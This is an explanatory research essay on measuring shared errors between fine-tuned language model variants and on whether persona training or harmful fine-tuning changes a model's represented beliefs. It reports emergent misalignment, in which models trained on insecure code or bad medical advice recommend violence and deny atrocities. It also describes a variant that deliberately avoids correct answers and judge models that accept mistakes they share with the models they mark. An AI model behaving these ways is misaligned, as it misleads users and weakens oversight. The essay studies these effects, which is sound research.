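Questions about oven temperatures test only beliefs that the researcher already suspects have changed. For a broader comparison, the researcher can give two variants the same multiple-choice exam on many subjects and compare their wrong answers. Results on the most common exams already exist for hundreds of other models and can serve as a reference.

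### Why a shared mistake points to a common origin

When two models both answer that Paris is the capital of France, they match because the answer is correct, and any competent model would give it. If both answer Lyon, the match needs another explanation.

Shared wrong answers are better evidence than shared right answers that two variants have the same world model. Suppose two unrelated models each get 80% of four-option questions right and make their mistakes independently. Both will be right on 64% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8). Both will be wrong on 4%, and because there are three wrong options, they will choose the same one on about 1.3%. Now suppose two variants, also 80% accurate, are both right on 76% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 14%. A shared right answer is about 1.2 times as likely from the variants as from the unrelated pair, but a shared wrong answer is more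 than 10 times as likely. Real unrelated models share many more mistakes than independent ones would, so the second ratio is too high, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

Scholars trace the descent of manuscripts through the errors that scribes copied from one another. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, named a test for language models after this method. For each source model, they discard the questions it gets right, because unrelated models often give the same correct answers. They keep a question if the source chooses the same wrong option in nearly any order of the options, the source prefers that option by a clear margin, and an unrelated model rarely chooses it.

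One example compares the pretrained checkpoint of Qwen2.5-7B with its instruction-tuned version and with the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B. On 40 random questions, the instruction-tuned version gave the same answer as the pretrained checkpoint 32 times, and the unrelated model did so 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the instruction-tuned version matched the checkpoint 39 times and the unrelated model matched it 10 times, the number expected from choosing randomly among four options. Over 770 pairs of models, the method separated related from unrelated pairs with an AUROC of 0.967.

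The selected questions are useful for proving that one model descends from another, but they are poor at detecting change. The parent model gave its answers to them much higher probability than the alternatives, so further training was unlikely to alter those answers. The random questions, on which the two Qwen2.5 checkpoints differed 8 times out of 40, are a better measure of how much training changed.

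### Error consistency, error agreement and CAPA

This table gives the two variants' results on an invented exam of 100 questions with four options each.

| | Variant B right | Variant B wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variant A right | 76 | 4 |
| Variant A wrong | 4 | 16, including 14 with the same wrong answer |

The variants give the same answer to 90 questions, but two accurate models would often agree even if they had nothing else in common. Three measures account for this in different ways.

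**Error consistency**, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, asks whether two models succeed and fail on the same questions. Let a₁ and a₂ be the models' accuracies, and let c be the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong. If the models failed independently, the expected share would be

e = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

and error consistency is the excess over this share, divided by the largest possible excess:

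error consistency = (c − e) / (1 − e)

In the example, c is 0.76 + 0.16, or 0.92, and e is 0.64 + 0.04, or 0.68. Error consistency is therefore 0.24/0.32, or 0.75. It would still be 0.75 if the variants had given different wrong answers to all 16 questions that both got wrong.

**Error agreement** looks only at those 16 questions and asks how often the wrong answers match:

error agreement = questions with the same wrong answer / questions both models get wrong

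This gives 14/16, or 0.875. Random choice among three wrong options would give 0.333. The measure excludes every question that either model gets right, so it doesn't show whether the models fail on the same questions.

**CAPA**, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, combines the two kinds of information. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed it from error consistency. It counts two answers as agreeing only if they are the same option. For questions with m options, the agreement expected from independent models is

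e = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

The second term is smaller than in error consistency because independent models that are both wrong usually choose different options. In the example, e is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. The observed agreement is 0.76 + 0.14, or 0.90, so CAPA is (0.90 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy, and a negative score means they agree less often.

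This calculation uses only the models' final answers, while the full version of CAPA uses the probability each model gives to every option. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products, which gives the chance that answers sampled from the two models would match. It also replaces each model's accuracy with the average probability the model gives to the correct option. Using probabilities prevents a tiny change in them from turning near agreement into complete disagreement. If one model gives two options 51% and 49% and the other gives them 49% and 51%, their top answers differ, though their probabilities are almost identical.

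With the full version, two identical models can get a low score. Suppose two copies of a model are 80% accurate and always give their preferred option a probability of 0.6, with the rest spread evenly over the other three options. Their CAPA is only 0.11, but it rises to 0.58 if the probability is 0.9. Fine-tuning that makes a variant more or less confident can therefore change its score without changing any of its answers. The researcher can avoid this by using the version based on final answers, or by also calculating each variant's CAPA with an exact copy of itself.

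### Unrelated models also err alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured error agreement on two public leaderboards. One belongs to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the other is Stanford's Helm. Both use versions of MMLU, a large set of questions on school, university and professional subjects. The paper then used regression to estimate how much a shared developer, a shared architecture and high accuracy each add to error agreement, with the other factors held fixed.

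| | Hugging Face | Helm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average error agreement | 0.423 | 0.60 |
| Level expected from random wrong answers | 0.127 | 0.333 |
| Added by a shared developer | 0.066 | 0.022 |
| Added by a shared architecture | 0.076 | No data |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 0.050 | 0.136 |

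The random levels differ because most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, while those on Helm have four. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would have if their wrong answers were random. The pattern also held outside multiple-choice exams. When 20 models rated how well 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions matched, their deviations from human ratings were strongly correlated.

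On Helm, high accuracy in both models increased error agreement about six times as much as a shared developer did, so the unrelated control has to match the variants' accuracy. The figure for architecture doesn't estimate the effect of common descent, because two developers can train the same design from scratch.

The scores of some individual pairs give more evidence about descent. The vision version of Llama 3.2 90B had an error agreement of 0.97 with Llama 3.1 70B, which is consistent with Meta having built the vision model on a related language model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 had an even higher score, 0.9987, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. Both models were wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave different wrong answers on only about four of them. A score this high is a strong reason to suspect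 a common origin, though it can't show what the connection is.

Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and averaged each model's CAPA with the models in its group that came from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Error consistency and CAPA based on final answers showed the same trend, so greater confidence can't be the only cause. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, since similarity rose only slightly on the hardest questions.

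The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models, possibly because developers train them on similar instruction data. Instruction tuning can have a large effect, as a comparison of Falcon and Llama models shows. Falcon3 7B comes in two designs from the same developer, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) and an alternative called Mamba. The pretrained checkpoints of the two Falcon models had a CAPA of 0.062, higher than the 0.042 between the Falcon transformer and Llama 3.1 8B. The order reversed among the instruction-tuned versions, with 0.111 for the two Falcon models and 0.173 for the Falcon transformer and Llama.

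These scores use the probabilities, so greater confidence may explain part of the increase. Still, an unrelated model used as a control for two instruction-tuned variants should also be instruction-tuned.

Whether a given level of error agreement is unusual depends on the exam as well as the control. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The error agreement of 0.875 in the invented exam would therefore be unremarkable on a test of Colombian law, although it is far above the average on Helm.

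Models with a common origin may also make errors that are little more alike than those of unrelated models on some tasks. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined Fermi problems, which ask for rough numerical estimates. On one set of questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. Errors from models in the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than those from other models. Models in a family are less closely related than variants of one base model, but the result suggests checking that an exam can identify models known to be related before using it to compare variants.

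### Correcting for tempting wrong answers

Error agreement and CAPA both treat all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen. Suppose a question about the capital of Australia offers Canberra, Sydney, Hobart and Darwin. Most models that get it wrong will choose Sydney, so a match on Sydney is weak evidence of a common origin, much weaker than a match on Hobart.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, take this into account by estimating how tempting the wrong options are from the answers of other models. They gave 38 models questions from ten benchmarks and collected five answers from each model to each question. Their measure, which can be called distractor-corrected agreement, starts from the rate of shared mistakes among questions that at least one model gets wrong:

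r = same wrong answer / at least one model wrong

In the invented exam, at least one variant is wrong on 24 questions and both give the same wrong answer on 14, so r is 14/24, or 0.583. When each model gives several answers per question, Tieman and Markou compare every answer from one model with every answer from the other.

The next step is to estimate what r would be for independent models. Let w₁ and w₂ be the models' rates of wrong answers. For each question, Tieman and Markou take the wrong answers from all the models outside the pair and calculate the chance that two of them match. The average of these chances is h. The expected rate is then

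r₀ = h × w₁w₂ / (w₁ + w₂ − w₁w₂)

where the fraction is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. The final score is

distractor-corrected agreement = (r − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

If all the wrong options are equally tempting, h is 1/3 and the score in the example is 0.57. If other models choose the same wrong answers so often that h is 0.8, the score falls only to 0.54. The correction is small because the expected share of questions that both models get wrong is only 4% in the formula. The variants in the example are both wrong on 16%, and most of the score comes from the gap between these two rates. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that their measure combines the tendency to fail on the same questions with the tendency to choose the same wrong answer.

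A shared tendency to fail on the same questions may just reflect their difficulty. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), which compared models' answers to the same questions in two languages, found that shared wrong answers were concentrated on hard questions. To isolate the choice of wrong answer, the researcher can apply the correction directly to error agreement:

(error agreement − h) / (1 − h)

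In the example, this gives 0.81 when h is 1/3 but only 0.375 when h is 0.8, so more than half of the apparent similarity disappears at the higher value. This formula is a suggestion for comparing variants and is simpler than the measure Tieman and Markou tested. Averaging h over the questions that both variants got wrong would be more exact.

The models used to calculate h should also be unrelated to the variants. If half of them came from the variants' base model, mistakes inherited from that model would look like the effect of tempting options, and the correction would remove the evidence that the variants share an origin.

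Tieman and Markou also asked whether models that write alike in open-ended conversation make the same mistakes. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference. The average corrected score was 0.141 for the pairs whose replies were closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart. A second measure, based on how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten the other's, did predict shared mistakes, with scores of 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Researchers therefore still need to give the exam to variants that express similar views in conversation.

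### Reading the result for two variants

Unrelated models also make some of the same mistakes, so shared errors suggest that two variants have a common origin only if they share more errors than a variant shares with a matched unrelated model. They suggest a change only if the variants share fewer errors than a variant shares with its reseeded twin (the same fine-tune with another random seed). The numbers in this table are invented.

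| Pair | Error agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Each variant and its own reseeded twin, on average | 0.95 |
| Darwin variant and medical variant | 0.875 |
| Each variant and an equally accurate unrelated model, on average | 0.60 |

The variants' score of 0.875 is 0.275 higher than the score for the unrelated model. A researcher who instead compared it with the random level of 0.333 would get a difference of 0.54 and attribute about twice as much similarity to the common base model. The variants' score is 0.075 lower than the twins' score, and the difference between the two training sets can explain at most that much.

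The twins may differ more than expected. Goel and colleagues report that fine-tuning on a different random subset of the data changed about 11% of predictions on tasks with two possible answers.

Error agreement can also change because the set of questions that both variants get wrong has changed. Suppose the medical variant has lost some knowledge and now fails easy questions that its base model got right. These new mistakes don't count in a comparison with the base model, but some of them count in a comparison with another damaged variant. It helps to sort the variant's answers by how the base model answered the same questions.

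- If the base model and the variant give the same wrong answer, the variant probably inherited the mistake.
- If the base model was right and the variant is wrong, the mistake is new. When the reseeded twin gives the same new wrong answer, the training data probably caused it. When the new mistakes of the two twins scatter over different options, damaged knowledge or chance is more likely.
- If the base model was wrong and the variant is right, training may have corrected the mistake, or the variant may have guessed well.

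The second group is the most useful for finding beliefs that may have changed. Averages such as CAPA make this group hard to see because they combine it with hundreds of inherited answers.

### Other reasons for the same wrong answer

Some models favour a particular position in the list of options. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 24 models 500 MMLU questions four times, moving every option to a new letter each time. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, chose "A" in 81% of its replies when the options were in their original order. It therefore seemed to know the answers to questions whose correct option was "A" but not to the rest.

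Ali then looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern followed the letter of the correct answer. When the answer options were reordered, the pattern had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.64 with the new letter and at most 0.16 with the question. Much of the effect came from one model, Llama 3.2 1B. A fine-tune of that model would probably have the same bias toward certain letters, so the model and its fine-tune would share many wrong answers for a reason unrelated to what they represent as true.

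Rotating the options removes most of this effect. Ali counts an answer as right only if the model chooses the correct option in all four orders. A model that guesses with a fixed letter preference will do this at most once in 256 questions on average. To compare wrong answers, the researcher can give the two variants the options in independently shuffled orders and match the answers by content. Two variants that always choose "A" would then have an error agreement of about 1/3, the random level. After rotation, Ali found only weak structure. Of the 276 pairs of models, the two pairs with the most closely related results were successive releases of the same model: Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini, and Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B.

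The random numbers used to sample answers can also create false similarity. Ali found that one model's answers to separate questions became correlated when every question in a run used the same sampling seed. Similarly, two variants that sample with the same seed may get the same questions right or wrong by chance. Each answer should have its own sampling seed.

If the answer key is wrong and both variants give the true answer, they are counted as making the same mistake. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined the answers of 37 models to MMLU-Pro and found seven questions on which at least 36 of them chose the same option that the key marked wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. If four of the 14 shared mistakes in the invented exam came from faulty keys, removing those questions would lower error agreement from 14/16 (0.875)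 to 10/12 (0.83).

Faulty answer keys usually explain only part of the similarity. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, an audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong answer in the key, and removing them changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%. Researchers should still check the key on questions where nearly all models give the same answer, because a few wrong entries can matter a lot in a short exam.

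Kim and colleagues found that language models used as markers in place of a fixed key overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept mistakes that they would make too. In an example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, although the Llama model had been more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the exam, by 51% to 41%. A marker from the same base model as the variants would therefore accept the inherited mistakes that the comparison is supposed to count.

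Some wrong options tempt people as well as models. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) found a correlation of 0.315 between the wrong options that models and people chose in reading tests. Some of the attraction may come from the options themselves. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine reading questions without their passages, 1,200 times each, and on three of them it chose the same wrong answer over 99% of the time. When Bradley removed the questions too, leaving only the options, the model still chose some options much more often than others, sometimes the same ones as before. Giving the variants only the exam's options would identify those they tend to choose without seeing the questions.

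A persona can also cause wrong answers that don't come from missing knowledge. If developers trained two unrelated base models to speak as Darwin, both might answer that an aether carries light. These shared mistakes would come from the character but would look like evidence of a common origin. A Darwin variant could also agree with its own base model much less often while still encoding everything the base model encodes.

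A persona that chooses wrong answers on purpose can have an error agreement with its base model that is far below chance. Suppose such a variant has the same knowledge as its base model and always avoids the option that the base model would choose. The two never give the same wrong answer, so their error agreement is 0, well below the random level of 1/3. If the base model is 80% accurate and the variant picks randomly among the other three options, CAPA is −0.13. Scores this far below chance suggest that the variant knows which answers to avoid, so reading them as a sign of different knowledge would be a mistake.

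### Why shared errors can't locate a belief

Error agreement misses the cake variant's false belief because it leaves out questions the base model answers correctly, and the base model correctly answers 350°F. CAPA includes the question but hardly changes. Suppose the invented exam had 1,000 questions with the same proportions, and training on the false documents made one variant fail five baking questions that both variants used to get right. Error agreement would stay at 0.875, and CAPA would fall from 0.71 to 0.70. Retraining a variant with a different random seed could easily change CAPA by that much.

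When both variants give the same wrong answer, we can't tell why from the answer alone. Suppose both say that a recipe needs 40 minutes in the oven when the answer key says 30. They might share a false belief about oven temperatures, misread the quantity of batter, make the same arithmetic slip, or have no relevant knowledge and favour round numbers. They could also hold different false beliefs that lead to the same answer. Ali concludes similarly about whole exams that a group of questions models get wrong together is not by itself evidence that they lack the same piece of knowledge.

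Averaging over more questions gives a more precise estimate of how similar the variants' mistakes are, but it doesn't separate these causes. To do that, the researcher has to examine each question on which a variant and its twin make the same new mistake, work out which false claim would explain the mistake, and test that claim with truth probes, challenges and tasks that depend on it.

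## Which signals separate a change of persona from a change of belief

The Darwin variant and the medical variant can both confidently state falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues tested variants of both kinds with truth probes, challenges and reasoning questions, in the most direct comparison so far between a new persona and a change in what a model represents as true. They conclude that role-play selects a persona, while training on harmful advice partly reshapes the model's worldview. The evidence for the first claim is strong, but the second is harder to establish, partly because of how the team measured it and partly because other studies explain emergent misalignment differently.

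### Fifteen characters and one set of bad advice

Sturgeon and colleagues studied ten historical people, among them Thucydides, Ada Lovelace, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer. In their summary, they explain that nobody really knows what a fictional villain is supposed to believe. Historical characters' beliefs are fairly well known, and their mistakes concern facts that the model has surely learned. For each character, the team mainly compared false claims that the character would have believed with matched false claims that the character would have rejected.

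The team changed the model in five ways.

- A system prompt described the character's identity, period, manner of speech and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt suggested the character without giving a name.
- Persona fine-tuning trained an adapter on 300 answers in the character's voice.
- Character training followed a longer procedure. Another model wrote answers that fitted a short description of the character's voice and worldview. The variant learned to prefer those answers to its own ordinary ones, and then learned from passages in which the character reflects on itself.
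- Training on bad medical advice produced emergent misalignment.

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence as a quick way to get money (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Sturgeon and colleagues' medical variant of Llama 3.3 70B gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 6% of the time, up from 0% before training. They tested its beliefs with 13 categories of true and false statements, ranging from Holocaust denial to capital cities.

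Questions about name, birthplace, period and so on also tested whether the characters had taken hold. The prompted Llama model answered as the character every time, and the fine-tuned variants did so 98% of the time. With 32 biographical facts in the prompt, the rate was only 50%, because the model often failed to recognise the more obscure people.

### What the tests found

The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. A lift of 1 would raise the score of a typical falsehood to that of a typical truth.

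| Training | Calibrated lift | Stands by the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning changed the model's voice far more than its treatment of facts. When challenged, the Darwin variant withdrew its claim about the aether but stayed in character, saying he was no physicist. The medical variant instead repeated, almost word for word, its claim that Pol Pot's evacuation of cities had done no harm.

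The persona variants also stood by some kinds of claim more often than others: 65% of the time for truths the character would have accepted, 14% for the character's own errors, and 0.5% for the matched falsehoods. So the persona made the variants a little more likely to stand by the character's errors, but they still stood by those errors far less often than by truths.

Character training lowered the probe scores of modern truths that the character's contemporaries would have rejected, and the variants denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the base model did. Prompting, biographical facts and persona fine-tuning did not lower the scores comparably.

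On the smaller Qwen 3 8B, the lifts came in the same order, at 0.04, 0.09 and 0.15. Variants stood by their claims 17% of the time after persona fine-tuning, 42% after character training and 43% after bad advice.

Ranking the fine-tuned models by how far their truth direction rotates gives a different order. At layer 56, the cosine between the fine-tuned and base models' truth directions is 0.82 after persona fine-tuning, 0.58 after bad advice and 0.40 after character training. The cosine of 0.97 that Sturgeon and colleagues cite for persona fine-tuning is an average at layer 30 over 30 characters, including fictional and contemporary ones.

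### How comparable are the lifts?

The lift of 0.28 for bad advice covers only the two of the 13 categories that rose most, denial of atrocities and praise for the people who committed them. The 56% and 82% in the same row of the results table cover all 13 categories. The published lifts average about 0.11 across all 13, close to the 0.12 for character training. For ordinary facts such as capital cities, the lift was 0.01, so the medical variant did not come to represent falsehoods in general as true.

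The 0.12 for character training is defined differently, as the lift for errors the character would have believed minus the lift for matched falsehoods, measured at layer 30. At layer 56, where the team measured the effect of bad advice, the same difference is 0.20 for character training and −0.03 for persona fine-tuning. The clearest gap at layer 56 is therefore between persona fine-tuning and the other two methods, character training and bad advice.

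The persona and character-trained variants were also tested with a system prompt that described their character, while the medical variant had no such prompt. Some of the 62% in the challenge test may come from following the prompt. The prompt can't explain all of it, because persona fine-tuning with a persona prompt reached only 14%. Testing the character-trained variants without the prompt would show how much of their commitment depends on it.

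Another problem with the challenge test is that the medical variant stood by false claims at high rates in every category, including ordinary facts whose probe scores had hardly moved. Sturgeon and colleagues interpret this as general rigidity. The Llama variant stood by its misaligned falsehoods 56% of the time and by true statements only 35% of the time, so a simple refusal to back down doesn't explain the result. But if the falsehoods had become ordinary knowledge, we would expect the variant to defend them about as often as truths. A persona that tries to mislead people would explain the preference for falsehoods at least as well as a change of belief would.

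Character-trained variants were more selective: they stood by the character's errors 62% of the time and by matched falsehoods 13.5% of the time. This 48.5-point difference is much better evidence of commitment to particular claims than the 62% alone.

Probe scores are only weakly linked to behaviour on individual claims. Among persona variants, the correlation between a claim's probe score and whether the variant defended it was 0.21, so the score accounts for about 4% of the variation. Variants defended roughly 7% of claims scoring one standard deviation below average and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above. The score is useful across hundreds of claims but a poor guide to any one of them. Within the categories used for the medical variant, the correlation was −0.05.

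### Which findings survive the controls

One of the two effects of character training, the fall in the scores of modern truths, depends on the probe. On Llama, it appears with a probe retrained on each variant but not with the frozen probe from the base model. A retrained probe might have learned to recognise the character's period instead of truth. To check this, Sturgeon and colleagues removed the direction that separates claims the character would have endorsed from claims it would have rejected, and the fall remained. The variants' denials in conversation are also evidence that the fall is real. On Qwen, the fall was small but appeared with both probes.

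The rise in the character's own errors has better support. It appeared on both probes, and 61% of it remained on Llama after the same direction was removed. The increase on atrocity claims after bad advice also appeared on both probes.

The amount of training doesn't explain the difference between role-play and bad advice either. The team trained variants on Ada Lovelace's in-character answers with the same settings and number of examples as the medical variants. With 7,049 examples, the Lovelace variant of Llama had a lift of 0.17 and reasoned from its false claims 26% of the time, compared with 0.44 and 91% for the medical variant. With 4,000 examples, the lifts were −0.03 for the Lovelace variant and 0.18 for the medical one. However, the control used only one character, and on Qwen with 4,000 examples, the Lovelace variant's lift was slightly higher than the medical variant's. The size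 of the effect is also uncertain, because the medical variant's lift was 0.44 here but 0.28 in the main experiment, with the same number of medical examples.

The effect isn't specific to medical advice. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 14B on insecure code, which contains no claims about history. Only 1.3% of this model's answers were misaligned, compared with 12.6% for the medical variant, but its lift on atrocity denial was still 0.23, compared with the medical variant's 0.41. However, its scores for claims that AI should dominate humans fell by 0.36, which is hard to explain if training simply gave the model the worldview of a hostile machine.

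On Llama, training on more bad advice increased the lift on claims about atrocities, from 0.21 with 4,000 examples to 0.51 for a variant trained on three harmful datasets. Scores for ordinary falsehoods also rose in the most heavily trained variants, so part of the increase came from a shift of the whole scale.

These controls make it likely that bad advice changes a network's internal representation of some untrained claims, and that ordinary role-play changes it much less. But they don't show whether the change is in the network's knowledge or in the character that uses it.

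### A villain that the network already contained

On one rival account, pretraining teaches a network to represent villains, and harmful fine-tuning makes those representations more active. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to test this account on four models. They compared each harmful variant with a variant trained on good advice in the same field, so that changes caused by the field would cancel out. Harmful training strengthened latents for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to unlock an "uncensored" assistant, and weakened latents for refusal and for the Assistant's identity.

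They then changed single latents while the models ran. Adding one villain latent to an aligned variant of Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, whereas harmful fine-tuning had made at most 35% misaligned. In the medical variant of Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening a latent for the Assistant's role cut misaligned answers from 23% to 2%. Latents picked at random from those that had shifted most almost never caused coherent misalignment.

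If one adjustment can restore nearly normal answers, the network has probably not lost the information it needs to give them. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the Assistant's role. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from behavioural evidence. Training on a character's conduct caused broad and lasting changes while preserving general capabilities. Preserved capabilities are only weak evidence that beliefs are unchanged, though, since a model can do well on exams and still hold a few new false beliefs about history.

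The method also somewhat favours the persona account, because the dictionaries predate the harmful training. They could show that old features had become stronger or weaker, but not that new ones had formed. Vetter and colleagues also did not measure truth scores while steering, so it is still unknown whether the villain latent also raises the scores of false claims about atrocities.

### Blurred and inconsistent personas

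Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. They compared the original models with variants trained on insecure code and variants trained on secure code. Each model answered a questionnaire about moral values as 100 different people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and answered every question ten times per persona on a scale from 0 to 5.

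GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings in 19% of its answers before training, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Across four models, a measure of how consistently they repeated their answers fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code, so most of the drop came with fine-tuning on code, whether or not the code was secure. None of the four models did detectably worse on a general knowledge exam.

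After Qwen3-235B was trained on insecure code, its activations for 1,000 personas varied along fewer effective directions. At the last layer, the number fell by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than the change after training on secure code. Shifting every persona equally toward a villain would leave this number unchanged. The evidence is preliminary because the reduction was small at most other layers and Costa and Vicente had only one training run for each kind of code. They also accept that a network could both adopt a darker persona and lose some of its ability to separate personas.

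In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained variants of Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six harmful datasets to test whether a single misaligned persona explained their harmful answers. They asked each variant whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI system or one of a misaligned system. Variants trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice picked the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of trials, while those trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice always picked the aligned one.

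The second group still gave harmful answers. When the team kept the worst of ten answers to each question, the security variant's answers were harmful 97% of the time. When the insecure-code variant had to identify its own answer from a pair, one of its harmful answers and a safe alternative, it chose the harmful one only 14% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same division between datasets, though less sharply.

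In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles. So a variant's description of itself is poor evidence of its persona and even weaker evidence of what it represents as true.

### Is the spread predictable from the training data?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, question whether a villain persona is needed to explain the spread of harmful behaviour. Using models' activations from before harmful training, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt. After training, the nearer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation between distance and harm of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The team averaged prompts in small groups and used the best layer for each combination, which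 can make a correlation look stronger, but the correlation was close to zero for the same models before training.

When the team prompted a model to be evil, the harm did not fall with distance. They take this as evidence against a general switch to an evil persona. It is stronger evidence that prompting and harmful training work differently, because training could still tie a persona to particular kinds of prompt.

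The form of the training data also mattered. Harmful datasets written as code caused 52.5% less misalignment on average than datasets with the same content written as advice. In one model, the misalignment directions learned from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those learned from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a variant trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

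The medical variant's lift may be larger on atrocity denial than on capital cities because statements about atrocities are closer to its training data in activation space. A researcher could test this by plotting each statement's lift against its distance from the training data. If distance predicts lift, it would explain the result without assuming that the variant has a coherent new view of history.

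*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another example of an apparently deep change with a superficial cause. A few good examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but this effect depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. With lengths equalised, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Any test of whether a change persists through further training therefore has to match answer lengths across the two datasets.

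### Misalignment without belief

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to the worldview account in *Knowingly Wrong*. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. About 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on the mildest errors in mathematics, and over 60% were after training on the most absurd ones. Overall, the less likely the model had found the wrong answers before training, the more misaligned it became.

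They then changed one fact at a time, using 12 recent events on which the model already strongly favoured the truth. After training, they measured how far the truth still outranked the falsehood on a truth probe:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / spread of scores on unrelated text

A high value means the variant still represents the original fact as true, and a negative value means it represents the false version as truer. All the variants stated the false version in their answers, but those that still believed the original fact more strongly were more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another, although one fact, about Pluto, didn't fit the pattern.

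The way the team produced the training answers also mattered. For one dataset, they told a model to assert the false claim and never admit it was false. For another, they gave the model a coherent story about a world in which the claim was true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, so the variants learned only from questions and answers. The answers produced with the coherent story caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and most variants trained on them came to represent the false version as the truer one.

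This is the opposite of what we would expect if misalignment came from believing the training data, but it fits the persona selection account well. If a network represents an answer as false, an Assistant that gives it anyway is probably dishonest, so training should shift the model toward dishonest characters. If the network comes to represent the answer as true, giving it is no longer evidence of dishonesty. In the first experiment, dishonesty was among the three traits whose directions in activation space moved most.

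The two studies scored different claims, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues scored the facts that they had trained the model to get wrong. Sturgeon and colleagues scored claims about atrocities and other subjects, but none of their 13 categories was about medicine. A medical variant could give higher truth scores to Holocaust denial while still representing the correct medical facts as true. An obvious next test would be to measure the truth scores that the medical variant gives to the claims it was trained on.

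The wrong-answer experiments also show that measures of belief can disagree. The more absurd the training answers were, the less clearly the truth probe separated such answers from correct ones in the trained variants. But in multiple-choice questions, the same variants still gave the correct answers more probability. A researcher who used only the probe might therefore have reported a new belief that the multiple-choice results didn't show.

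### What each account predicts

The table lists what the rival accounts imply for the measures in the earlier sections. Most of these predictions are inferences that the original papers did not test.

| Account | Truth scores of untrained falsehoods | With the persona removed | Repeated answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shifted worldview | Rise on both the frozen and the retrained probe | The false claims remain | Stay consistent |
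| Stronger villain features | Rise little, or only while the features are active | Correct answers return | Stay consistent |
| Collapse of personas | Change unevenly | The effect is hard to predict, because the roles have blurred | Become more extreme and less stable |
| Inconsistent persona | Not specified | Harmful answers and self-descriptions may change separately | Conflict between kinds of task |
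| Spread by similarity | Rise most for statements close to the training data | The effect still depends on distance | Not specified |
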